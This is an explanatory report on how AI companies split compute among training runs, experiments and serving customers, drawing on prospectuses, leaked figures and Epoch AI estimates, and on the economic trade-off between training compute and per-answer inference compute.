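# How AI companies divide scarce computing power among training, serving customers and research experiments

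## What does an AI company use its computing power for, and when is it short?

An AI company's compute fleet is all the AI chips it can use at a given time, whether owned or rented. Some chips run finished models to answer users and customers, which is called serving or, in most of the literature, inference. Others carry out the final training runs that produce released models. The rest run experiments, which include small trials, test runs, generating artificial training data and training full models that are never released. Final training runs and experiments together make up research compute. Most chips can do any of this work, but a chip in use for one purpose is unavailable for the others, so the company has to keep deciding how many to assign to each.

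### From small trials to daily serving

Before the final training run, researchers have to settle a model's design, data and training method. They train small models to compare the options, then repeat the promising ones at larger sizes, because a technique that helps a small model may not help a large one. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) also count generating synthetic data and training unreleased models as work that comes before a final run. Runs that prepare for a big one are called "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI. Some of this earlier work uses a lot of computing power. Meta used 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, and never released the model, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Under Denain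 and Wu's definition, all of that computation counts as experimental.

The final training run has two parts, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text, predicting each next fragment of a word, and after each batch the chips adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. Thousands of chips work in step for weeks or months, constantly exchanging results. In post-training, the company fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training favours whatever scored well. Much of the chip time in reinforcement learning goes into writing the attempts, so the work is more like serving customers than like pre-training.

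After release, the numbers that make up the model stay fixed. Chips hold copies of the model and generate answers a fragment at a time, for as long as the company offers it. The total computing power used for serving grows with every request, whereas a training run happens once.

AI companies now also run their own models as agents that write code, launch experiments and read the results. This involves the same computation as serving a customer, but its purpose is research, so it belongs with experiments. An outsider who sees only that a chip is running a finished model cannot tell whether it is serving a customer or doing research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed the prospectus that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published before its stock market listing. He concluded that "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, is the core of the company's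 business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

### Measuring a fleet

Companies and analysts measure computing power in money, in H100-equivalents or in operations performed, and the same fleet of chips can look quite different depending on the measure.

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of theoretical computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. A chip that a company rents but leaves idle still counts in full.

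Operations performed, or FLOP, are the additions and multiplications that actually go into a model. The link between operations and money is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that does useful arithmetic. Denain and Wu use this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At 30% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 9.4 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs $19 million. At 10% utilisation, the same run costs $56 million. Both rates are realistic. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pre-training and fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix, which suggests that people outside the companies know these numbers only roughly.

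Experiments also use chips less fully than final runs do. Jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and hardware sits idle between trials, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep every chip busy. So experiments account for a larger share of spending than of computing operations. If a company spends equal sums on both, and utilisation is 15% in experiments and 30% in final runs, the final runs perform two thirds of the operations. A statement that a company "spends half its compute" on something is therefore ambiguous without a unit, such as dollars or operations.

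Spending also doesn't track capacity closely. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 42% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Yet at the end of that year its data centres drew roughly three quarters as much power, and by Epoch AI's central estimates it had 68% of OpenAI's capacity in H100e. Epoch AI suggests several reasons, including that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, which would make its annual spending low relative to its December capacity, and that it rents many cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google.

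### How large the fleets are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) has the best public figures, which cover research and serving together at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
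| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, against the roughly 16 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide at the time.

Some rows are more reliable than others. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave nearly the same result, 1.64 million. Anthropic's row is based mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. For DeepMind and Meta, the parent company owns far more chips than its AI lab uses, and nobody outside knows the lab's share. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at between a third and two thirds of Google's total, and calls part of its own method guesswork.

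A small part of this capacity cannot move between uses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their own platforms, and Epoch AI estimates that this used about a tenth of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. The developer may have no operational control over such chips and so be unable to switch them to research.

All five figures are now a year old, and the fleets are growing fast. OpenAI's power capacity grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Its computing capacity in H100e grew even faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more per watt. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI infers from this that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple again.

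### Contracts that bill for idle chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and the rental terms determine how quickly the cost of a fleet can fall. Under a take-or-pay commitment, the customer pays the same for capacity whether or not it uses it. *Take-or-Pay vs Purchase Commitment* (Sean, 2026) explains that the bill starts once the provider delivers the chips.

Companies accept these terms partly because shorter contracts cost more. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared disclosed contracts and found that customers who sign for three to six months pay about $40 million a year per megawatt, while those who sign for five years pay between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Providers also prefer long contracts. CoreWeave (2026), a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, reports that most of its revenue comes from committed contracts.

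Anthropic's prospectus shows how large such promises can be. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft regardless of how much capacity it uses, though it pays only as the capacity arrives. Across all of its purchase and lease obligations, most of which are for computing, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Mowshowitz gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that pace, which is less than the obligations due in those twelve months. The company has therefore planned on growth, but it also had $131 billion on hand, so the obligations are not a sign of distress.

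It is harder to tell how firmly OpenAI is committed. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an unaudited newsletter tally, lists $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts and reports no disclosed cancellation terms for most of them.

Take-or-pay contracts make much of a company's computing power a fixed cost in the short run. If the company halts its experiments for a month, its bill stays the same, though it can use the freed chips to serve customers or rent them to a subtenant. Over several years it has some control over the bill, since it can sign fewer new contracts and let old ones lapse.

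Some computing contracts, however, can be ended early. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. By late November, Anthropic was returning chips and SpaceX was cutting its rents, according to Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). On those terms, using capacity for an experiment costs the company money, because it could instead give up the capacity and stop paying for it within a few months.

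### Three kinds of scarcity

"Compute is short" can describe three situations that have little in common.

In a chip shortage, a company has money and customers but cannot get enough hardware. A little capacity is usually still on offer at short-term rates several times the long-term ones, but large blocks are not. Chip factories, power connections and building sites all take time to expand, and delivered chips still need installing. Overheating racks held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025. A company that rents from its competitors may also lose capacity to them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

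In a money shortage, chips are available but the company cannot pay for them. AI companies commit to far more hardware than their profits would cover, so they depend on investors and lenders, and on the cost of capital, which is the yearly return these demand. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one financing arrangement, in which Anthropic promised to lease Google's TPU chips for five years. That commitment limits Anthropic's later choices, but it allowed a company created for the purpose to borrow $34.5 billion to buy the chips. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, a supplier that gains from the sale, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic defaults. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest protected portion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection.

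Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for mid-2026, since much of this debt was arranged before Anthropic's revenue took off. But a supplier backed 87% of the chip loan, and one company's borrowing during a boom is weak evidence of what lenders would do after a bad year. CoreWeave, which has to borrow to buy the chips it rents out, was already paying 9.75% interest on notes it issued in April.

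When demand falls, an AI company has more chips than its customers need and less revenue to pay for them. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has been trying to move these customers to multi-year deals with minimum payments. If it fails and the slump lasts, its fixed bills will leave it short of money even while chips sit idle.

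The market can move between these conditions quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic's prospectus still described the market for compute as "intensely competitive". In late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Soon afterwards brokers said that some AI developers had committed to more servers than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The brokers were talking about startups, and the fall in rents, only a few weeks old, may not last. Still, a company subletting its spare chips will recover less of their cost if its rivals are trying to do the same.

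## How do AI companies divide their computing power now?

OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more on research than on serving customers in the periods with a usable breakdown. Final training runs took between a tenth and a quarter of research spending at the three companies where analysts have estimated their cost. Most of these figures come from leaked investor documents or prospectuses, and each company categorizes its costs differently, so interpreting a figure requires knowing how it was calculated.

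### OpenAI in 2024

The fullest breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024, and comes from documents that the company shared with investors that September and that journalists later saw. According to Epoch AI, the documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research. The research figure was amortised, meaning that the company spread the cost over several years of accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and so doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then added training and research together because it could not tell where OpenAI draws the line between them. This gives $5 billion for training and research and $1.8 billion for serving, or 74% and 26% of the total.

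The doubling is a guess, but other assumptions would change the result only a little. Taking the $1 billion at face value would give research 69% of the total, and a three-year spread would give it 77%. A bigger problem is that the documents probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI estimates that these could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting that many more chips as serving customers would cut the research share to 59%. The figures for the last quarter of 2024 are also projections, since the documents date from September.

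OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion provides a rough check on these figures. With $1.8 billion spent on serving customers, its serving margin, the share of revenue left after paying for that computation, was about half, which Epoch AI finds plausible. That left at most $1.9 billion for research compute, which cost $5 billion, so investors had to cover the rest.

Epoch AI estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs by pricing the runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges give a total of $130 million to $1.2 billion. GPT-4o, the company's main model for most of that year, took an estimated 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which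 would have cost $19 million to $94 million at 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. All the final runs together came to roughly $500 million, or about a tenth of research compute. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is very loose, but even its upper end is less than a quarter of the research total.

### A smaller share of a bigger budget

OpenAI's compute spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. There is much less evidence on how the company divided the 2025 total. A rough working assumption is an even split between research and serving customers, or about $8 billion each. On that assumption, the research share fell from 74% to 50% in a year, although research spending rose by more than 60%, because spending on serving more than quadrupled.

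The split didn't have to be exactly even for research spending to grow while its share shrank. Both happened if research received between 31% and 74% of the 2025 total. A falling research share at a company growing this fast is therefore weak evidence that the company is cutting research. If OpenAI spends the planned $50 billion in 2026, research could drop to 17% of the total and still get as many dollars as in 2025.

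### Anthropic in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so research took 60% of the total. Both figures are based on reporting by The Information in December 2025. The research figure is what Anthropic spent on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to mean all research compute. Epoch AI inferred the serving figure from Anthropic's 40% gross margin on revenue of $4.5 billion. That margin implies a cost of sales of $2.7 billion, all of which Epoch AI treats as serving.

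The $2.7 billion may be a little high, because cost of sales usually includes some other items, such as customer support and payment fees. The two parts do add up exactly to the $6.8 billion that The Information reported for Anthropic's cloud spending that year, but this is only mildly reassuring because all the numbers came from the same outlet.

Anthropic's 60% research share is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 74%. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from the equivalent Microsoft products and did not pay for the chips. Anthropic's serving figure therefore includes use through other companies' cloud services, which OpenAI's omits. By Epoch AI's estimate, this use took about a tenth of Anthropic's computing power, and excluding it raises Anthropic's research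 share to 67%, which closes about half the gap with OpenAI.

Anthropic, like OpenAI a year earlier, depended on investors to pay for research. After covering the cost of serving customers, Anthropic had $1.8 billion of their payments left, less than half of what its research compute cost.

### Anthropic's prospectus

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. Even if research took barely more than half, Anthropic spent more on research compute in those six months than in all of 2025. If everything not spent on serving customers went to research, that came to at least about $6 billion.

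Revenue for the same months was $16.3 billion, according to Parekh. If serving cost less than $3 billion, the serving margin was at least 82%. The headline of Palazzolo's article about the prospectus, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a similar figure. If 85% is the serving margin, serving cost about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill, and research could have received up to $6.5 billion.

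A rise from 40% to more than 80% within a year is very large. Anthropic's revenue was running at seven times its 2025 rate, while its spending on serving had only about doubled. Cheaper serving or higher prices may explain much of this, but the company may also have counted different things as serving in the two sets of figures. The apparent rise in the research share, from 60% to two thirds or more, is uncertain for the same reason. Still, there is no sign in the published numbers that serving customers was crowding out research, even though sales were growing very fast.

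Revenue from customers had also begun to cover the cost of research. It exceeded total compute costs by $7.4 billion, and Mowshowitz reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year.

Kahn, writing in Fortune, gives $9.7 billion as the cost of Anthropic's computing for research in the first half of 2026, but that is more than the company's whole compute bill for the period. The figure is most likely Anthropic's total research and development expense, including researchers' pay. With research compute at $6 billion to $6.5 billion, other research costs would need to be $3.2 billion to $3.7 billion. Anthropic's personnel costs were $1.9 billion in the second quarter alone, much of it in stock, so pay could account for most of that. Epoch AI's estimate of everything Anthropic spent in 2025, including staff, is coincidentally also $9.7 billion, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

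Anthropic's compute bill then grew by about 77% in three months, from roughly $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Compute rose from 48% to 58% of revenue. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) traces the company's spending from $433 million in 2023 and finds it growing faster than OpenAI's, which triples each year.

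Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill does not separate research from serving, and the split is hard to estimate from revenue. At a serving margin of 85%, serving would have cost about $2.6 billion, or 26% of the bill. At 70%, it would have cost $5.1 billion, or just over half. The higher ratio of compute spending to revenue could therefore reflect more research, more expensive serving or more expensive chips. Chip prices were certainly part of it, because Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones. It plans to replace them with long-term capacity as new data centres open.

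### Anthropic's measurement of its own allocation

Anthropic has also begun to measure where its computing power goes. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The allocation figures describe one week, from 13 to 20 July 2026.

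Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety research that week and calls the figure conservative, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site. The estimate excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the computation behind safety classifiers, the programs that check for misuse. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less computation than training a leading model, so the figure does not measure safety's share of the research effort.

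Press reports disagree about what a second number, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as the safety share of the research carried out by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research. The second reading seems more likely because, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and such a limit would require measuring how much they use.

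On either reading, both percentages are shares of research compute, so they don't measure the split between research and serving customers. They also don't separate final training runs from experiments. One week is a short sample, because a large training run starting or ending could change the proportions considerably. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

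### Final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai

Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these totals with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind the companies' released models. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute between October 2024 and September 2025, and 22.6% of it went to final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million between July 2024 and June 2025, 12.3% of it on final runs. OpenAI's share in 2024 was 9.6%.

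Companies pay for a model's development months before they release it, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later. They counted the models MiniMax released in 2025 and those Z.ai released from October 2024 to September 2025. At companies this small, wrongly including or excluding one large run could noticeably change the result.

They then converted each model's estimated number of operations into dollars, using the formula given earlier. Because they did not know the companies' utilisation or rental prices, they ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values. In each run, they used the same price and the same set of utilisation rates for all models, because they considered these to reflect market conditions more than the individual model. An error in either therefore shifts every model's estimate in the same direction and does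 not average out.

Denain and Wu give no error ranges for the three headline shares, though they describe the uncertainty around each as wide. For example, their median estimate for the cost of training MiniMax's video model, Hailuo 02, is $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. At the top of that range, the model would account for 36% of MiniMax's research compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final-run share falls to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because it excludes the Hailuo training runs but still counts the rest of the research spending on Hailuo in the total.

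The published numbers for Hailuo 02 also seem inconsistent with the estimate that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute. Denain and Wu say that the $18 million for Hailuo 02 is about 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs, which would make that total about $45 million, or 32% of research compute. For Z.ai, the true share of final runs may be lower than the estimated 12.3%, because its disclosed spending covers only fees to outside computing providers and omits hardware that the company owns.

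The basic finding still holds, because final runs would have to cost more than twice the estimate at MiniMax, and four or five times the estimate at Z.ai and OpenAI, to reach half of research spending.

### The figures side by side

| Company | Period | Research compute | Serving | Research share of total | Final runs as share of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
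| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion, if the split was even | about $8 billion, if the split was even | about 50%, weakly supported | – |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | – |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | probably $6.0–6.5 billion | less than $3.0 billion | probably 67–73% | – |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $9.9 billion together with serving | – | – | – |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | – | – | 22.6% |
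| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | – | – | 12.3% |

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are missing from the table because their computing power comes out of a parent company's larger fleet.

### What the accounts hide

Free users take up chips but bring in no revenue. A company can book the cost of serving them as a cost of sales, or as marketing, since free access attracts paying customers. The choice matters most when an analyst estimates costs from a profit margin, as Epoch AI did for Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic booked free use as marketing, the $2.7 billion leaves it out. The 2026 estimate also leaves out free use if "customers" means only those who pay.

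Companies' own use of their models is harder to classify. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for checking whether companies have slowed their AI research, treats this "internal inference" as a separate category. It includes tests of new models, coding agents that work for employees, and the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. Because the computation is the same as for answering customers, a company could count it as either serving or research.

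AI companies are probably using more computing power to run their own models for research. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's figures are based on tasks, so they can't be converted directly into numbers of chips. But a company that moves research work from people to agents will run its finished models much more, even if it serves no additional customers.

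Some computation can contribute to both serving and research, as when a company answers a customer's request and later trains a model on the exchange. Dean and Larsen would report such traffic separately, as a part of serving that feeds back into research. They also list safeguard classifiers separately, because these run alongside serving but don't answer requests.

A company's spending on research can also differ from research's share of its computing capacity when the company pays very different prices for its chips. Suppose that Anthropic's short-term capacity in the third quarter cost twice as much per unit as its long-term capacity, which is within the range that Cape Fear Advisors found in disclosed contracts. The $5.0 billion of short-term compute would be half of the bill but only a third of the capacity. If research cost $7 billion in all and used all of the short-term chips, it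 would account for 71% of the spending but 61% of the capacity. If serving had used the expensive chips instead, research's share of the capacity would have been larger than its share of the spending.

Low utilisation in experiments also makes final training runs a larger share of research operations than of research spending. If experiments use their chips half as efficiently as final runs do, the share for final runs rises from 9.6% of spending to about 18% of operations at OpenAI, from 22.6% to 37% at MiniMax, and from 12.3% to 22% at Z.ai. Final runs remain a minority at all three companies, but a model that tracks operations should use these higher shares.

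No published breakdown shows idle chips separately. These include spares kept ready for failures, machines under repair and newly delivered racks not yet in use. A company has to assign their cost to research or serving, or split it between the two.

Dean and Larsen's proposal would remove some of these ambiguities. Companies would log every job in chip-hours, convert different chips to a common unit, report idle capacity separately and publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version would be too easy to cheat, for example by using chips outside the reported fleet or labelling research as something else. They estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to deceive the auditors.

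## How far can computing power spent on training replace computing power spent on serving users?

A company can often reach a given quality of answer in two ways. It can use more computing power in training so that each answer needs less, or it can use less in training and let the model run longer on each answer. As long as this trade-off is possible, a company has reason to use roughly as much computing power for the final training run as for serving the model.

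### Ways to make the trade

One option is to train a smaller model on more text. A model's size is the number of its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or fragment of a word), and answering takes about two. A model half the size therefore costs half as much per token to serve, but it gives worse answers unless it learns from more text. Researchers estimate the loss in quality with the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

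Error = E + A ÷ P^α + B ÷ D^β

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that remains however large P and D become. Researchers fit the constants to the results of many training runs. For a fixed training budget, the error is lowest at around 20 tokens per parameter. Companies often use far more tokens per parameter, which is called overtraining. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) mentions Meta's Llama-2-7B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens for 7 billion parameters, or about 290 per parameter, and Google's Gemma 2-9B, with about 890 per parameter.

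Near 20 tokens per parameter, a company can shrink the model slightly with almost no extra training compute, because the error curve is flat around its lowest point. Each further reduction in size takes more extra compute. Below a certain size, extra training can't make up for the smaller model, because the term A ÷ P^α alone exceeds the error that the company will accept, and training on more text doesn't reduce that term.

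Pruning removes the parameters that contribute least from a finished model, usually with some further training to recover lost performance. In distillation, a model learns to reproduce the answers of a larger model, or of one that reasoned for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes how DeepMind used distillation to train AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. The program searched through thousands of continuations before each move, and DeepMind then trained its neural network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. After many repetitions, the program reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Training had replaced some of the search, but far from all of it. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a company succeed with this repeated form of distillation in language models.

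A company can also trade in the other direction, by letting a model reason at greater length or try a problem several times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 10% of the time therefore has a 65% chance of producing at least one right answer in ten attempts. The company then has to find the right answer among the ten, which is easy for a program that comes with tests and hard for an essay. A bigger model uses more computing power on every request, whereas extra reasoning can be limited to the requests that need it. Ord gives the example of spending 1,000 times as much computing power on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple one.

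### Why the two costs should be comparable

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works out how much a company should spend on each side. Let T be the compute for the final training run, I the compute per answer, and N the number of answers that the model will give in its lifetime. Suppose that quality stays the same as long as

T^a × I^b = constant

where a and b measure how strongly quality responds to a proportional increase in each. The company wants to minimise the total, T + N × I.

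If it increases training by 1%, it pays 0.01 × T more. It can then reduce the compute per answer by about a/b per cent without losing quality, which saves 0.01 × (a/b) × N × I. More training is worthwhile until the cost equals the saving, which happens when

T ÷ (N × I) = a/b

If a and b are equal, the company should use as much compute for training as for serving. In Epoch AI's example, a company uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) for training and 100 for serving. If it uses ten times as much compute for training, it can serve the same answers with a tenth as much, so the total falls from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

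Now suppose demand quadruples. If the company keeps the same model, it uses 10 for training and 40 for serving, for a total of 50. If it trains a new model with 20 instead, each answer takes half as much compute, so serving also takes 20 and the total is 40. Training compute and total serving compute have each doubled, although the company gives four times as many answers.

With other exponents, the total computing power used for training and the total used for serving users both grow in proportion to N^(b/(a+b)). If demand quadruples, both increase by a factor of 1.6 when a is twice b, and by a factor of 2.5 when b is twice a.

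The rule applies to money as well as to operations. If an operation costs more in serving than in training, perhaps because serving uses the chips less fully, the company will perform fewer serving operations, but the ratio of spending will still be a/b.

A company loses little by missing the best ratio slightly. If the exponents are equal, spending twice as much computing power on training as on serving, or the reverse, raises the total by only 6% over the minimum. A fourfold imbalance adds 25% and a tenfold one 74%, so the argument rules out extreme splits but gives companies little reason to aim for exact parity.

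### Estimates of the exchange rate

Epoch AI takes its exchange rates from a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson. The first two columns of figures below give the largest trade the survey found for each technique, and the last column gives the result of applying the rule to the average exchange rate over that range.

| Technique | Change in training compute | Opposite change in compute per answer | Training's share of the combined cost |
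|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more text | 16-fold | 5-fold | 37% |
| Pruning | about 10-fold | about 10-fold | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, expensive checking | 10-fold | 28-fold | 59% |
| Repeated attempts, cheap checking | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 67% |

Ord, drawing on the same survey, estimates that ten times more compute per answer improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. That implies a training share of 50 to 68%. All these shares mean that training and serving use comparable amounts of compute, but they come from a single survey that predates today's reasoning models. They are also averages, whereas the best split depends on the exchange rate at the company's current allocation.

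That rate changes as the company shifts computing power between training and serving. Once a company has overtrained, pruned and distilled its models as far as it can, further demand will increase the computing power it needs for serving, with no more savings to offset the increase, while the amount it uses for training stays the same. Epoch AI considers this the most likely way its conclusion could be wrong. According to Ord, the benefits of extra reasoning also often level off after computing power per answer has grown by a few factors of ten.

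The rule also assumes that the company knows N in advance. In the example above, a company that plans for a quarter of the demand it gets will spend 50, when 40 would have been enough. A company must also pay for training before the first customer arrives, so a high cost of capital favours a smaller training run and more expensive answers.

The calculation leaves out experiments. If they cost the same whatever the size of the final run, the rule applies only to the final run. But if a bigger final run needs proportionally bigger experiments, their cost belongs in T, and total research compute should be comparable with serving compute. We can't tell from OpenAI's 2024 figures which version is right, because final runs cost about a quarter as much as serving and all research cost nearly three times as much.

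### Evidence from newer models

Roberts and colleagues tested whether a company that plans to sample its model repeatedly should train it differently. They gave each of 106 versions of small language models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, the same compute for answering, so smaller models could make more attempts. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model (one trained on more data than is standard for its size) had 37 million parameters and could make about 27 attempts, at least one of which was correct 49.9% of the time. The best model trained with the standard ratio of data to parameters had 455 million parameters, could make about two attempts, and scored 27.3%.

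The overtrained models scored best on all eight tests. They also scored best on the three tests that the researchers repeated after fine-tuning the models, though the best degree of overtraining was then somewhat lower. This is good evidence that the techniques can be combined. However, the largest model was far smaller than those that companies sell, and the scoring assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt without extra effort. Roberts and colleagues also fixed the training and answering budgets separately, so they did not test how a company should divide one budget between them.

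Reasoning models complicate the trade because they need extra training before they can make good use of long answers. Ord reproduces OpenAI's results for o1, the company's first reasoning model. Its mathematics scores rose with both more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. A company can reach a given score with less of one and more of the other, but a company that wants the best possible model will increase both. Compute spent on reinforcement learning may also replace less serving compute than the same amount spent on pre-training. Ord reports that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training in Grok 4, without a clear jump in performance.

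Anthropic's most recent figures suggest that final runs can be cheap compared with serving. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the company's chief science officer, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $190 million at 30% utilisation or $560 million at 10%. Serving probably cost Anthropic at least $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on the estimate given earlier, which would pay for about 13 such runs at the lower price or four at the higher. The training figure doesn't cover every model, and a few may have been much larger, so the gap may be smaller. Still, together with OpenAI's 2024 figures, this suggests that companies spend less on final runs than on serving, though probably not by a factor of ten.

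### Whether the same chips can do both jobs

Most AI chips can both train and serve, but not equally well. Training is limited mainly by how fast a chip does arithmetic, as *TIDE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning systems, points out. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, so memory speed often matters more. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said in the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that high-bandwidth memory is especially important for serving.

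A fleet's capacity to serve users can grow at a different rate from its peak arithmetic speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents, which is based only on 8-bit computing capacity, would leave out much of the growth in capacity for running agents.

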